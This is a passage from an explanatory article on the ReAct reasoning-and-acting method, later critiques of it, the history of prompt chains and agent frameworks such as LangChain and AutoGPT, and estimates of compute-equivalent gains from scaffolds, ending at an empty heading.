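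The table shows one of the six worked examples that the researchers wrote for the prompt, with its thoughts and observations shortened. The task is to find the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny (an episode of mountain building) extends into.

| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the area that the eastern sector extends into, then its elevation | `Search[Colorado orogeny]` | It was an episode of mountain building in and around Colorado |
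| 2 | This doesn't mention the eastern sector | `Lookup[eastern sector]` | The eastern sector extends into the High Plains |
| 3 | Now find the elevation of the High Plains | `Search[High Plains]` | The name refers to two different regions |
| 4 | The American region is the right one | `Search[High Plains (United States)]` | The land rises from about 1,800 to 7,000 feet |
| 5 | This answers the question | `Finish[1,800 to 7,000 ft]` | None |

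This is a two-hop question, since one page names the area and another gives its elevation. The model could not have written the thought in step 4 at the start, because the ambiguity of "High Plains" only appeared in the third observation. On questions like this, the model wrote a thought before every action. In longer tasks, such as household games, it wrote thoughts only at some points, which it chose itself.

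### Mixed results on questions and claims

Yao and colleagues tested a frozen PaLM with 540 billion parameters on HotpotQA and FEVER. For comparison, they made an actions-only prompt by deleting the thoughts from ReAct's examples, and an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt by deleting the actions and observations. The scores are percentages of correct answers, and HotpotQA answers had to match the reference exactly.

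| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain-of-thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Majority vote over 21 chains of thought | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Actions only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| ReAct first, then the vote if needed | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| The vote first, then ReAct if needed | 34.2 | 64.6 |
| Best system trained for the dataset | 67.5 | 89.5 |

ReAct beat chain-of-thought by 4.6 points on FEVER, where checking the source helps because a true claim and a false one may differ only in a small detail. On HotpotQA, ReAct scored lower than both chain-of-thought and a prompt with no reasoning or search. Its two-point gap with chain-of-thought may be chance, though, because ReAct with the same model scored 27.4% in this test but 29.4% in a separate one on 500 randomly chosen questions.

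The thoughts themselves added about two points on each dataset compared with actions alone.

One of the two combined methods ran ReAct first and switched to the majority vote if ReAct had not answered within seven steps, or five on FEVER. The other started with the vote and switched to ReAct if the most common answer received less than half the votes, which suggested that the model did not reliably know the answer.

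The best combination scored almost eight points higher than ReAct on HotpotQA, but most of that gain came from sampling many answers. The majority vote alone scored 33.4% without any lookups, and adding ReAct raised this by only 1.7 points. On FEVER, adding ReAct raised the score by 4.2 points. The combinations matched the 21-chain vote with only three to five chains.

### Fewer invented facts, more faulty reasoning

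To see why ReAct did not do better on HotpotQA, Yao and colleagues sampled 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers from each method and labelled them by hand. The table lists the causes of the incorrect answers.

| Cause | ReAct | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts or reasoning | 0% | 56% |
| Faulty reasoning, including loops | 47% | 16% |
| Search returned nothing useful | 23% | Not applicable |
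| Right answer that did not match the reference | 29% | 28% |

Looking facts up evidently reduced invention but did not eliminate it. Even among ReAct's correct answers, 6% relied on invented facts or reasoning, compared with 14% for chain-of-thought. The samples are small, and 47% of 50 is not a whole number, so it is unclear how many answers that column covers. The difference between 0% and 56% is still large.

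ReAct typically failed by repeating its previous thoughts and actions instead of trying something new. Yao and colleagues suspected that greedy decoding was partly to blame. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, so it lacks the random variation that might break a loop. The model also had trouble recovering from a search that returned nothing useful.

The last row of the table suggests that the HotpotQA scores understate both methods. If the samples are representative, about a fifth of all questions were answered correctly but marked wrong. Some reference answers were also out of date. One question asked about the size of a hotel that had grown since the dataset was created, and only ReAct found the current figure.

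### Larger gains in a household game and a shop

ALFWorld is a text-based game in which the player types commands such as "go to coffeetable 1" to complete household tasks. A game can have more than 50 locations and take an expert more than 50 steps. There are six types of task, such as heating an object or putting two objects somewhere. The prompt contained two worked examples of the same type as the test game.

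Yao and colleagues wrote three examples for each type of task and combined them in pairs to make six prompts. They ran each prompt on 134 new games.

| Method | Games completed |
|---|---|
| ReAct, best of six prompts | 71% |
| ReAct, average of six prompts | 57% |
| ReAct, worst of six prompts | 48% |
| Actions only, best of six prompts | 45% |
| BUTLER, best of eight runs | 37% |

The paper's headline result is based on the 71% scored by the prompt that happened to do best on the test games. The 57% average is a better estimate of what a new prompt would achieve. The advantage of thoughts does not depend on picking the best prompt, because ReAct beat actions alone with all six pairs of examples, with a success rate 33% to 90% higher in relative terms.

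Without thoughts, the model often failed to break a task into parts or lost track of what had happened. In one game, it kept trying to take a pepper shaker from a sink that did not contain one.

BUTLER, the trained system in the comparison, had learned by imitating 100,000 expert games for each type of task. Yao and colleagues mention in a footnote that another team had done much better than BUTLER by fine-tuning GPT-2, a small early OpenAI model, on 3,553 games. They left that system out of the comparison because it was trained on all the task types together.

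The content of the thoughts also affected PaLM's performance. In one test, modelled on Inner Monologue, the researchers restricted the thoughts to the current goal and the current step toward it. The thoughts left out when a step was finished, what should come next and where an object was likely to be. With these restricted thoughts, the best prompt completed 53% of the games.

WebShop is a simulated store with 1.18 million real products, where the model has to buy an item that fits a request, such as a nightstand with drawers and a nickel finish for less than $140. ReAct met every requirement in 40.0% of 500 tests, compared with 59.6% for human experts. Prompting the model to act without reasoning, using a single worked example, succeeded in 30.1%, about the same as a system trained on 1,012 human shopping sessions (29.1%). Adding reasoning raised the success rate by ten points, partly by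 helping the model connect a request with a product's listed options.

People could also intervene by editing the model's written thoughts. In one ALFWorld game, the model failed after writing a thought with an invented statement in it. A person deleted that sentence and added a hint to a later thought, and the model then completed the task. This was a single demonstration, and Yao and colleagues left systematic tests to later work.

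### Smaller models needed training

Prompting alone did not make ReAct work well in smaller models. With the 8- and 62-billion-parameter versions of PaLM, ReAct did worse on HotpotQA than answering directly, chain-of-thought or actions only. Yao and colleagues thought these models could not learn both reasoning and acting from a few examples.

Fine-tuning the smaller models on 3,000 ReAct runs that had ended in correct answers reversed the order, making ReAct the best of the four methods. With ReAct, the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model outperformed every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter model, and the fine-tuned 62-billion-parameter model outperformed every prompting method on the 540-billion-parameter model.

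Fine-tuning on direct answers or chains of thought worked much worse than fine-tuning on ReAct runs. According to Yao and colleagues, the first two mainly teach a model to memorize facts, some of which may be invented, while ReAct runs teach it to look facts up. A model can use that skill on questions whose answers it never saw in training.

### Did the thoughts do the work?

In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) argued that ReAct succeeded in ALFWorld because the prompt's examples resembled the test games, and that the thoughts contributed little. They tested this by changing the examples but not the games. A peer-reviewed version, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), added an actions-only prompt and tests on WebShop.

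In some versions of the examples, the researchers changed the thoughts. One version put all of an example's thoughts at the beginning, so the model saw a general plan followed by actions. Another replaced the thoughts with a placebo sentence such as "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step."

The researchers also made the examples less similar to the test game by replacing the names of objects and places with synonyms, such as "refrigerator" for "fridge", or by using two examples of a different type of task. The table gives the percentage of ALFWorld games completed.

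| Model | Actions only | ReAct | All thoughts first | Placebo thoughts | Synonyms | Examples of another task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.3 | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.0 | 50.7 | 61.9 | 41.0 | 47.6 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 | 70.0 | 26.7 | 40.0 | 36.6 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3 | 56.6 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 50.0 | 6.6 |

The last column is the critique's strongest evidence. All four models almost always failed when the examples came from another type of task, even though up to 80% of the actions were the same. In a related test, where the examples involved placing one object and the game required placing two, GPT-3.5 Instruct's success rate fell from 52% to 9%, even though the model only had to do the same thing twice.

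However, similar examples cannot explain why ReAct beat actions alone in 2022. Yao and colleagues used the same example games in the prompts with and without thoughts, so both methods benefited from the similarity. The dependence on similar examples is also not specific to mixing thoughts with actions. With all the thoughts placed before the actions, GPT-3.5 Turbo's success rate still fell from 46.6% to 10.4% when the examples came from another task.

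The evidence about the thoughts themselves is mixed. GPT-4 did far better without them, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did somewhat better. The other two models did better with them, and both got worse when a placebo replaced them. Claude 3 Opus fell from 56.6% to 30%, which does not fit the claim that the content of the thoughts hardly matters. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus played only 60 games per prompt, so each of their scores has a margin of error of up to about 13 points. (The published intervals are narrower because they match a sample of 100 games for every model.)

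Putting the thoughts first helped three of the four models, but this is easier in ALFWorld than elsewhere because the general plan to find an object, take it and put it somewhere holds for a whole game. Bhambri and colleagues acknowledge that this would not be possible in an environment that keeps changing. It would also not work for the High Plains question, where the model did not learn until the third observation that it needed a more specific search.

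The output format may explain some of the low scores. GPT-4o completed no games with any of the prompts because it added explanations that the game could not parse, and the researchers chose not to write a more tolerant parser. All four models in the table also scored far below the older text-davinci-002, which had completed 78.4% of the games with ReAct in Yao and colleagues' own test.

The WebShop scores are too low to distinguish the methods. No model exceeded 8% with any prompt, whereas ReAct with PaLM originally scored 40.0%. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that the scores were lower because their randomly chosen requests were less similar to the example than the original requests were.

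Neither version of the critique tested HotpotQA or FEVER. For those datasets, ReAct used the same few randomly chosen training questions as examples for every test question, so close similarity between the examples and the test questions is a less likely explanation there. The thoughts had added only about two points on those datasets.

### The loop in 2025 and 2026

Many newer models learn to alternate reasoning and actions during training, as the fine-tuned PaLM models did, so they depend less on examples in the prompt. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report on models from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes runs as repeated sequences of reasoning, action and observation, much like ReAct's. The developers call this interleaved thinking and keep all earlier reasoning in the context. They report that keeping it consistently improves results but give no figures with that claim.

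Later papers differ on whether keeping earlier reasoning helps. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found that keeping it improved results by about 2–5% on a test of tool use over several turns. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) found that deleting it shortened the total input by more than 60% without lowering the average score on 80 coding, office, security and web tasks.

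Those experiments concern old thoughts, and a model can still write new ones before it acts. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) tested an agent after removing the place where one part of it wrote its thoughts. The share of ARC-AGI-1's abstract grid puzzles solved within two attempts fell from 57.5% to 51.75%. Chain-of-thought without the agent's other parts solved 30%, so most of the agent's advantage came from dividing up the work and checking the results by running code.

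ReAct is also a common baseline for comparing models and agents. *VAKRA* (2026), a benchmark with up to 328 tools in one subject area, runs every model in a ReAct loop because the loop has no built-in planner, so the scores depend mainly on the model. *AgentFugue* (2026) runs Claude Opus 4.5 and other leading models in the same kind of loop for a similar reason.

Limiting the number of turns is still a normal safeguard. *Beyond Reactivity* (2025), which tests whether agents find problems without being asked, limits its ReAct baseline's turns to prevent infinite loops.

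More elaborate versions of ReAct aren't always worth the extra tokens they use. *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?* (Simhadri, 2026) compared several of them using Gemini 2.5 Flash. On HotpotQA and FEVER, methods that sampled several runs often used three to five times as many tokens for fairly small gains. The most accurate method retried after failures, but the experiment decided when to stop by checking the correct answers, which a real user would not have.

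In *DeReAct*, Vohra, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether separate checks improve the basic loop. In plain ReAct, the same model proposes each action and decides when the task is finished. DeReAct adds a critic, which can reject an action before the program runs it, and a context manager, which rejects a final answer that the observations don't support. The table shows how these additions changed the single-attempt success rate on GAIA (a set of research questions) and SWE-bench Verified (a set of real software problems).

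| Main model | Change on GAIA | Change on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | +6.5 points | +7.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +4.2 points | +5.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +1.0 point | −0.3 points |

The checks helped the weaker models most, though Sonnet's gain on GAIA could be chance. With Opus 4.5, the strongest model, plain ReAct did about as well. The checker's quality also mattered. With the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as its context manager, Opus scored three to five points lower on GAIA than with plain ReAct.

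Some of plain ReAct's successes were guesses. Vohra and colleagues looked at GAIA attempts in which the context manager had rejected an answer from Opus and DeReAct had then failed. Plain ReAct solved 15.6% of the matching attempts, but only a fifth of those correct answers were grounded in evidence the agent had found.

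## How were chains of model calls built, and what did the first frameworks add?

A chain is a series of model calls in which the output of one call becomes part of the next call's input. Most chains of 2021 and 2022 followed steps that a person had laid out beforehand, although in ReAct the model chose each step as it went. Splitting up a task often improved the result and made mistakes easier to locate, but each extra step could introduce another error. The first frameworks appeared in late 2022 and supplied ready-made code for the parts that most chains shared.

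### One task, several prompts

Google researchers released their first work on chains in October 2021. *AI Chains* (Wu, Terry and Cai, 2022) gives the example of a user who wants to make blunt feedback on a talk friendlier and add suggestions for each problem. The feedback lists three problems with Alex's talk: the slides had too much text, the talk had no clear structure, and Alex did not engage the audience. When given the whole task in one prompt, the model wrote a mostly impersonal paragraph that did not give concrete advice on all three problems.

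The first call in the chain split the feedback into a list of problems. A separate call for each problem then suggested improvements, and a final call combined everything into a friendly paragraph. The separate calls kept the suggestions about slides from influencing those about structure, which matters because a model that writes a long text in one go tends to repeat itself.

Wu and her colleagues reviewed 73 existing demonstrations to find out what a model could do well in a single call, and derived eight basic operations.

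| Operation | What one call does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Assigns the input to a category | Decide whether a question is answerable |
| Factual query | Asks the model for a fact | Give the population of a US state |
| Generation | Writes something new | Write a two-sentence horror story about breakfast |
| Ideation | Lists ideas | Suggest ways to improve crowded slides |
| Information extraction | Picks out details | Find the airport codes for a trip |
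| Rewriting | Changes the form of a text | Turn first person into third person |
| Split points | Divides one text into several | List the problems in Alex's feedback |
| Compose points | Merges several texts into one | Write the final paragraph for Alex |

The interface showed the chain as a flow chart. Users could reword a step's prompt, correct its output before the next step used it, or add, remove and reconnect steps.

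Twenty people at a large software company tested the interface. They included designers, linguists and data analysts, but no machine-learning experts. Each person either rewrote Alex's feedback or made at least ten English–French flashcards for a trip to Paris. They did the task once with a chain and once with an ordinary text box, in varying order. Both versions used the same 137-billion-parameter LaMDA model.

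| Measure | Chain | Text box |
|---|---|---|
| "Helped me think through the task" (out of 7) | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| "Gave me control" (out of 7) | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| "The result matched my goal" (out of 7) | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Runs repeated with no change to the text | 36% | 51% |
| Edits that refined the model's output | 77% | 41% |
| Average time | 14.6 minutes | 12.4 minutes |

Two raters compared 20 pairs of results without knowing which version had produced which. One preferred the chain's result in 17 pairs (85%) and the other in 16 (80%). The difference in time could be due to chance.

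The researchers had designed a chain for each task in advance, so the study measured the combined benefit of a good plan and separate calls. With the text box, four of the ten people making flashcards used the model only to translate, although the supplied prompts showed that the model could also write the English sentences. The chain already included a step for thinking of situations a traveller might meet. People also edited the results by hand, so the raters' preference does not show how well the model would have done alone.

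A fixed plan also had drawbacks. Nine participants found the chains more complex and harder to learn, and three said they would prefer the text box for trying out ideas.

### What went wrong when people built their own

*PromptChainer* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, March 2022) shifted the focus from using chains to building them. Over three months, two software engineers and three designers tried to build their own chains and reported what made it difficult.

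The first difficulty was that a model outputs text, and the next step may need that text in a particular form. For example, a step that looks up one artist at a time cannot use a numbered list of artists until code splits it. The second was that a small change to a prompt could change the form of the output, such as from short phrases to a numbered list, which could break every later step. The third was that a poor or unsafe output early in the chain could spoil all the later steps.

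PromptChainer therefore included small pieces of ordinary code for common conversions, and it let users test a step alone or pause the chain to correct an intermediate result. Three designers and a developer used it to build chains averaging 5.5 steps. One of them wanted a story to finish with "The End" and added those words to the outline, but the step that expanded each outline point into a paragraph produced "The End The End The End". The solution was to add the words afterwards with a line of ordinary code.

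The same story was about Morris, who hates eating flies, but its last sentence implied that he loved them. Each paragraph came from a separate model call that had no access to the other paragraphs. This separation had helped with Alex's feedback, but it was a disadvantage here because the paragraphs of a story depend on one another.

### A chain as a probability model

*Language Model Cascades* (Dohan, Xu and colleagues, July 2022) described chains mathematically. A model can produce different text each time it runs, so the paper treated each piece of text in a chain as a random variable. A cascade is a program that samples these variables one after another, possibly with loops and conditions.

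Chain-of-thought prompting is a simple case with three variables: a question *Q*, a thought *T* and an answer *A*. In simplified code, the program is:

```
thought = sample("thought", question)
answer = sample("answer", question, thought)
```

The probability of an answer is then

*p*(*A* | *Q*) = Σ *p*(*A* | *Q*, *T*) · *p*(*T* | *Q*),

where the sum runs over all possible thoughts. The formula has the same form as REALM's, with a thought in place of a retrieved document.

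Suppose a model is asked whether 91 is prime and has only two possible thoughts, with invented probabilities. With probability 0.6 it writes that 91 is 7 × 13, and then answers "no" 95% of the time. With probability 0.4 it writes that 91 is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and then answers "no" only 10% of the time. The overall chance of the correct answer, "no", is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.61.

In practice, a program cannot sum over every possible thought, but it can use the most likely one, or sample several and take a majority vote on the answers.

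The description also makes it clear what a check does. A verifier is a further variable that takes the value 1 if a thought looks valid. If the verifier accepts the first thought 90% of the time and the second 20% of the time, and the program discards rejected thoughts, the chance of answering "no" rises to

(0.6 × 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.10) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 0.84.

A cascade can also call a tool, such as a calculator, between two samples. Dohan and colleagues hoped that programmers could apply general statistical methods to any chain, for example to choose its prompts, but tested only the simplest method, sampling and discarding failures.

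Dohan and colleagues ran one experiment, a version of Twenty Questions limited to ten questions. One copy of LaMDA was given a secret word and another tried to guess it. The program replaced the secret word wherever it appeared in an answer, because the first copy sometimes revealed it. They reported success on 29% of the tasks, mostly with concrete words such as "apple" and "cow".

### How errors add up

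If each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time and the failures are independent, the whole chain succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Checking the work can raise this rate a great deal, depending on where in the chain the check comes. The table allows one retry after a detected error and does not count the resources the checks use.

| Arrangement | Chance that all ten steps are right | Average number of steps run |
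|---|---|---|
| No checks | 60% | 10 |
| Perfect check at the end, then rerun the whole chain | 84% | 14 |
| Check after each step that catches half of all errors | 77% | 10.25 |
| Perfect check after each step | 97.5% | 10.5 |

If a perfect check follows each step and a failed step is retried once, the step fails only when both attempts fail, which happens 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. Checking only at the end is less effective because a single mistake means repeating nine steps that were right.

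These figures assume that a retry has a 95% chance of success, independent of the first attempt. But a model may well misread a question the same way twice, especially with greedy decoding. The 60% can also be too low. If the same few difficult questions cause most of the failures at every step, more of the other questions pass every step.

Good checks are not always available. WebGPT's program could test exactly whether a quotation appeared on a page, but there is no equally simple test for whether a paragraph summarizes the page fairly.

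Dividing a task into steps helps only if the steps are sufficiently easier than the whole. Suppose a single call solves a task half the time. A chain of three independent steps does better only if each step succeeds more than about 79% of the time, since 0.79³ is about 0.5. If the single call succeeds 90% of the time, each step must succeed about 96.5% of the time to match it.

### Making each step easier

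*Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) uses one prompt to show a model how to break a task into smaller requests, each easier than the whole. A program sends each request to a handler and adds the result to the first prompt's input. The handler may be another prompt with its own worked examples or an ordinary tool such as a search engine.

One task was to take the fourth letter of each word in "Herbert Alexander Simon" and join them with spaces, giving "b x o". The handlers split the name into words, found the fourth letter of each and joined the results. GPT-3 had trouble finding a letter by its position, so the researchers divided that step between two handlers, one that listed the letters with their numbers and one that picked the right entry from the list.

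The worked examples for the full task used three words. With four or five words, Decomposed Prompting still answered close to 100% correctly, while chain-of-thought's accuracy fell noticeably. Khot and colleagues also tried writing the whole procedure, including the numbered letters, in a single chain-of-thought prompt. The single prompt did worse than separate prompts, so the improvement did not come only from giving the model a better procedure.

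Khot and colleagues also raised scores without improving the reasoning, by adding a second model call to read the chain of thought and extract the answer. Programs for grading these answers usually looked for the number after the words "answer is" and missed it if the model had phrased its conclusion differently. With the second call, accuracy rose from 36% to 50.6% on GSM8K and from 78% to 95% on MultiArith, a simpler set of arithmetic problems.

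### Asking the next question

Some questions are hard because the model has to combine facts that it can recall separately. In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues took questions for which a model could answer every sub-question and measured the share it still got wrong, which they called the compositionality gap. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) reports a gap of around 40%. Larger versions of GPT-3 recalled more facts, but the gap did not shrink, according to The Decoder's *New prompt method lets GPT-3 answer questions better*.

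The Self-Ask method prompts the model to write a follow-up question before answering the original one. The program can let the model answer the follow-up question or send it to a search engine. It then adds the answer to the model's input, and the model can ask another question or give its final answer. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) reports that Self-Ask outperformed chain-of-thought prompting by a few percentage points on three sets of multi-step questions.

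Self-Ask, like ReAct, lets the model choose the order of steps. *Demonstrate-Search-Predict* (Khattab, Santhanam and colleagues, 2022) argued that a program should control the order and give the model one small job at a time. Its system, DSP, combined a frozen GPT-3.5 model with a frozen retriever that searched Wikipedia.

To answer "How many storeys are in the castle David Gregory inherited?", a DSP program first has the model write a search query to find out which castle Gregory inherited. The retriever finds a passage naming Kinnairdy Castle. The model then writes a second query about the castle's storeys and, in response to a final prompt, answers the question from the passages.

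The "demonstrate" stage supplies worked examples for these prompts. The program tries training questions with known answers and keeps the runs that end in the right answer, including their search queries. A person has to provide only questions and answers, whereas Self-Ask's examples also needed handwritten intermediate steps.

| Method, all with GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA answers matching exactly |
|---|---|
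| No search | 28.3% |
| Self-Ask | 25.2% |
| Self-Ask with an improved prompt | 28.6% |
| One search with the original question | 36.9% |
| DSP | 51.4% |

The comparison favours DSP in some ways. DSP wrote ten queries for each search and took a majority vote over 20 answers, while the two simplest methods gave one answer each. Khattab and colleagues had also used this dataset while developing their programs. Self-Ask had to use their retriever instead of Google, and its follow-up questions were often poor queries for that retriever. For example, "What is the name of the national park?" is clear to someone who has read the previous question, but a search query has to specify which park. The researchers found that asking for a self-contained search query was an important part of the improved prompt.

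### Ought's attempt to improve chains step by step

Ought, a nonprofit research organisation, wanted models to work in steps that people could inspect, for safety reasons. In 2022 it published the *Factored Cognition Primer*, a tutorial on writing programs that divide a question among many model calls. It covers programs that repeatedly split questions into sub-questions, stage debates between models, search for information and verify answers.

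In January 2023, Reppert and colleagues at Ought tested a way to improve such programs. A developer starts with a simple chain, compares its answers with correct ones, finds the step that caused each failure and improves that step. To make this practical, they built ICE, a tool that records the input and output of every call, even when a program makes thousands.

They applied the method to Elicit, Ought's research assistant, which answers questions about scientific papers. The original program used a small ranking model to choose one paragraph, then gave that paragraph and the question to GPT-3.5. The table compares this program with the best one they developed, using papers or questions set aside for testing.

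| Task | Test items | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a medical trial used a placebo | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| Describe the placebo | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| List the experiments in a paper | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| List the groups in each trial | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| Report how well participants followed the treatment | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Answer questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

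Most of the original errors came from choosing the wrong paragraph. In the task about following the treatment, the program wrongly reported 51 times that the paper did not mention the subject, and each time the paragraph it had selected lacked the information. The improved program could use several paragraphs. It measured how likely GPT-3.5 was to respond that each paragraph did not contain the answer, and kept the paragraphs where this probability was low. It also included worked examples in the final prompt to show the model how much detail to give.

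Some of the improvement therefore came from better examples and from using a stronger model to choose the paragraphs, rather than from adding steps. In one version of the trial-groups task, adding a step to discard unneeded paragraphs even lowered accuracy, from 72% to 56%.

The recorded steps also showed that a plausible plan was not always useful. For the placebo task, the researchers had imitated their own reasoning by having the program identify each group in the trial and ask whether that group received a placebo. Almost all of the gain came from a simpler part of the program, which asked about every paragraph and combined the answers. A short list of keyword rules, with no language model, got 94% of the yes-or-no answers right but scored only 10% on describing the placebo.

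### Dust, LangChain and GPT Index

By late 2022, developers were repeatedly writing the same code to fill in prompts, call a model, read its output and handle errors. Three projects turned this code into products or libraries.

Stanislas Polu, a former OpenAI researcher, built Dust, a web service for designing and running language-model applications. An application consists of blocks, such as a model call, a search or a piece of code, and each block can use the results of earlier ones. Developers can inspect each block's output, much as in PromptChainer.

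Harrison Chase released LangChain, a Python library, in October 2022. It included prompt templates, which are fixed texts with gaps for the user's input, and a shared interface for calling models from different companies. Its chains passed one call's output to the next. Its agents let the model choose a tool at each step, and early versions included ready-made implementations of Self-Ask, ReAct and MRKL. A developer could try one of these methods in a few lines of code instead of reconstructing it from a paper.

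Jerry Liu's GPT Index, from November 2022, handled documents too long for a model's context. Its first index was a tree. The program cut a document into pieces, had the model summarize groups of pieces, then summarized the summaries until only a few remained at the top. To answer a question, the model read the top summaries, chose the most relevant one and worked down to the original text. The model didn't have to read the whole document for each question, but it could follow the wrong branch if the upper summaries left out a detail. Liu renamed the project LlamaIndex in 2023.

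These libraries offered convenience, since a programmer could have given models the same abilities without them. Critics questioned how convenient they were. In July 2023 the data scientist Max Woolf, who had tried to build a recipe chatbot with LangChain, complained that it made simple things complicated. Its demonstrations worked, but he found them hard to adapt. The software-testing company Octomind removed LangChain in 2024 after using it in its product for about a year. Its engineers had been spending as much time understanding and debugging the library as building features.

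The complaint has a basis in how chains work, because the exact wording of a prompt affects the result, and a library that builds the prompt internally makes that wording harder to see and change. Chase responded to Octomind by pointing to LangGraph, a newer library from the same company that leaves the prompts and the order of steps to the developer. Frameworks also had practical advantages that the critics' short examples did not need, such as existing connections to many databases and models.

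### From AutoGPT to the frameworks of 2026

In March 2023 Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, a program that took the idea of an agent further. The user gave it a name, a role and a few goals. GPT-4 then wrote a plan, criticized it and chose a command, such as searching the web, saving a file or starting another agent. The program repeated these steps in a loop like ReAct's. By default it asked the user to approve each command, but in "continuous mode" it ran them without asking.

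AutoGPT attracted wide attention within weeks, but users found that it often repeated itself, lost track of its goal or ran up costs without finishing. An open-ended goal can require dozens of steps that depend on one another, and AutoGPT relied mainly on GPT-4 to check its own work.

Later frameworks kept the loop and added more control around it. LangGraph can save a run's state, so a program can resume after a failure or wait for a person's approval. LangChain 1.0, released in October 2025, adopted as its standard design a model that calls tools in a loop, and moved many older chains to a separate package. DSP developed into DSPy, which automatically tests different prompts and worked examples and keeps those that score best.

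Developers in 2026 can also use kits from the companies that train the models. OpenAI's Agents SDK handles tool calls and transfers tasks between agents. Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK provides the same agent loop and file tools used in Claude Code, its programming assistant.

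## How can the gain from a scaffold be measured?

The simplest measure is the difference between a model's scores with and without the scaffold, but a point on one test does not represent the same improvement as a point on another. To compare gains across tests, one can estimate how much extra training would have raised the score by the same amount. That estimate is rough, especially for scaffolds, and it still depends on a fair test of the scaffold.

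### Why points are not comparable

ReAct's written reasoning added about two points on HotpotQA and ten in WebShop, but it wasn't necessarily five times as useful for shopping, because equal gains in points can remove different shares of the errors. An improvement from 90% to 95% removes half of the errors, while one from 40% to 45% removes a twelfth. Some scores, such as CIDEr scores for captions, aren't percentages.

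One way to measure a tool's gain is to compare it with the gain from scaling up the model. Five points from a tool is a large gain if ten times as much training adds only two points, but a small one if that training adds 30.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, turned this idea into a number. They looked at techniques that improve a model after its initial training, including tools and scaffolds. Suppose developers train a model with an amount of computation *C* and then add such a technique. Let *C*′ be the computation needed to train a model that reaches the same score without it. The compute-equivalent gain is

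*C*′ / *C*.

A gain of 5 means that the technique improved the score as much as training with five times the computation would have. The definition assumes that developers split the computation optimally between a larger model and more training text.

Toolformer shows how to get from scores to a ratio. On the arithmetic problems of ASDiv, it scored 40.4% and GPT-3 scored 14.0%. Training GPT-J, the model inside Toolformer, took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations, and training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³. A plain model would need more computation than GPT-3 to match Toolformer, so the gain is greater than

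(3.1 × 10²³) / (1.5 × 10²²) ≈ 20.

This is only a lower limit, and it doesn't show which part of Toolformer produced the gain. Toolformer scored slightly above GPT-3 even with its tool calls turned off, so by the same calculation, fine-tuning alone would account for a gain of more than 20.

### Estimates for five kinds of technique

Davidson and colleagues calculated gains from results in other papers rather than running experiments, and sorted the techniques into five classes. The table gives examples, with the computation used for any fine-tuning as a share of the original training computation.

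| Class | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning cost | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Tools | WebGPT | About 13 on ELI5 questions | 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Chain-of-thought | About 9 on GSM8K | None | Up to 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | Over 10 on short programming problems | None | About 80 times |
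| Choosing among answers | A trained verifier that picks from 100 solutions | Over 26 on GSM8K | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Better data for fine-tuning | Minerva, trained on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science questions, over 67 on harder mathematics | 10% | Unchanged |

Most of the gains were more than fivefold, and some were more than twentyfold. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, helped carry out the study and published a summary under the same title. The summary's opening line gives the range as 5 to 20 times, for less than 1% of the training cost, but a later passage gives it as 5 to 30 times.

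The benefit of tools varied widely by task. Toolformer's gain was over 7 on general question answering, but its translation tool made no significant difference. WebGPT's figure of 13 comes from a comparison of models that all had the browser, so it does not measure the browser's effect. In that comparison, using eight times as many demonstrations helped more than increasing the model from 13 to 175 billion parameters.

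The main estimate for scaffolds is for LATS (Language Agent Tree Search), which tries several actions at each step, estimates how promising they are and explores the best ones further. GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with ordinary few-shot prompting. The gain is put at 10 because outside estimates suggest that training GPT-4 took about ten times as much computation as training GPT-3.5. OpenAI has not published the figure for either model.

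Davidson and colleagues gave no value for most other scaffolds. Some papers had too little data, and many scaffolds let a model do things it can't do alone. No amount of extra training on text would let PaLM pick up a sponge without a robot, so the ratio has no meaning for SayCan. Davidson and colleagues suggested comparing agents with one another instead.

### Where the estimate breaks down

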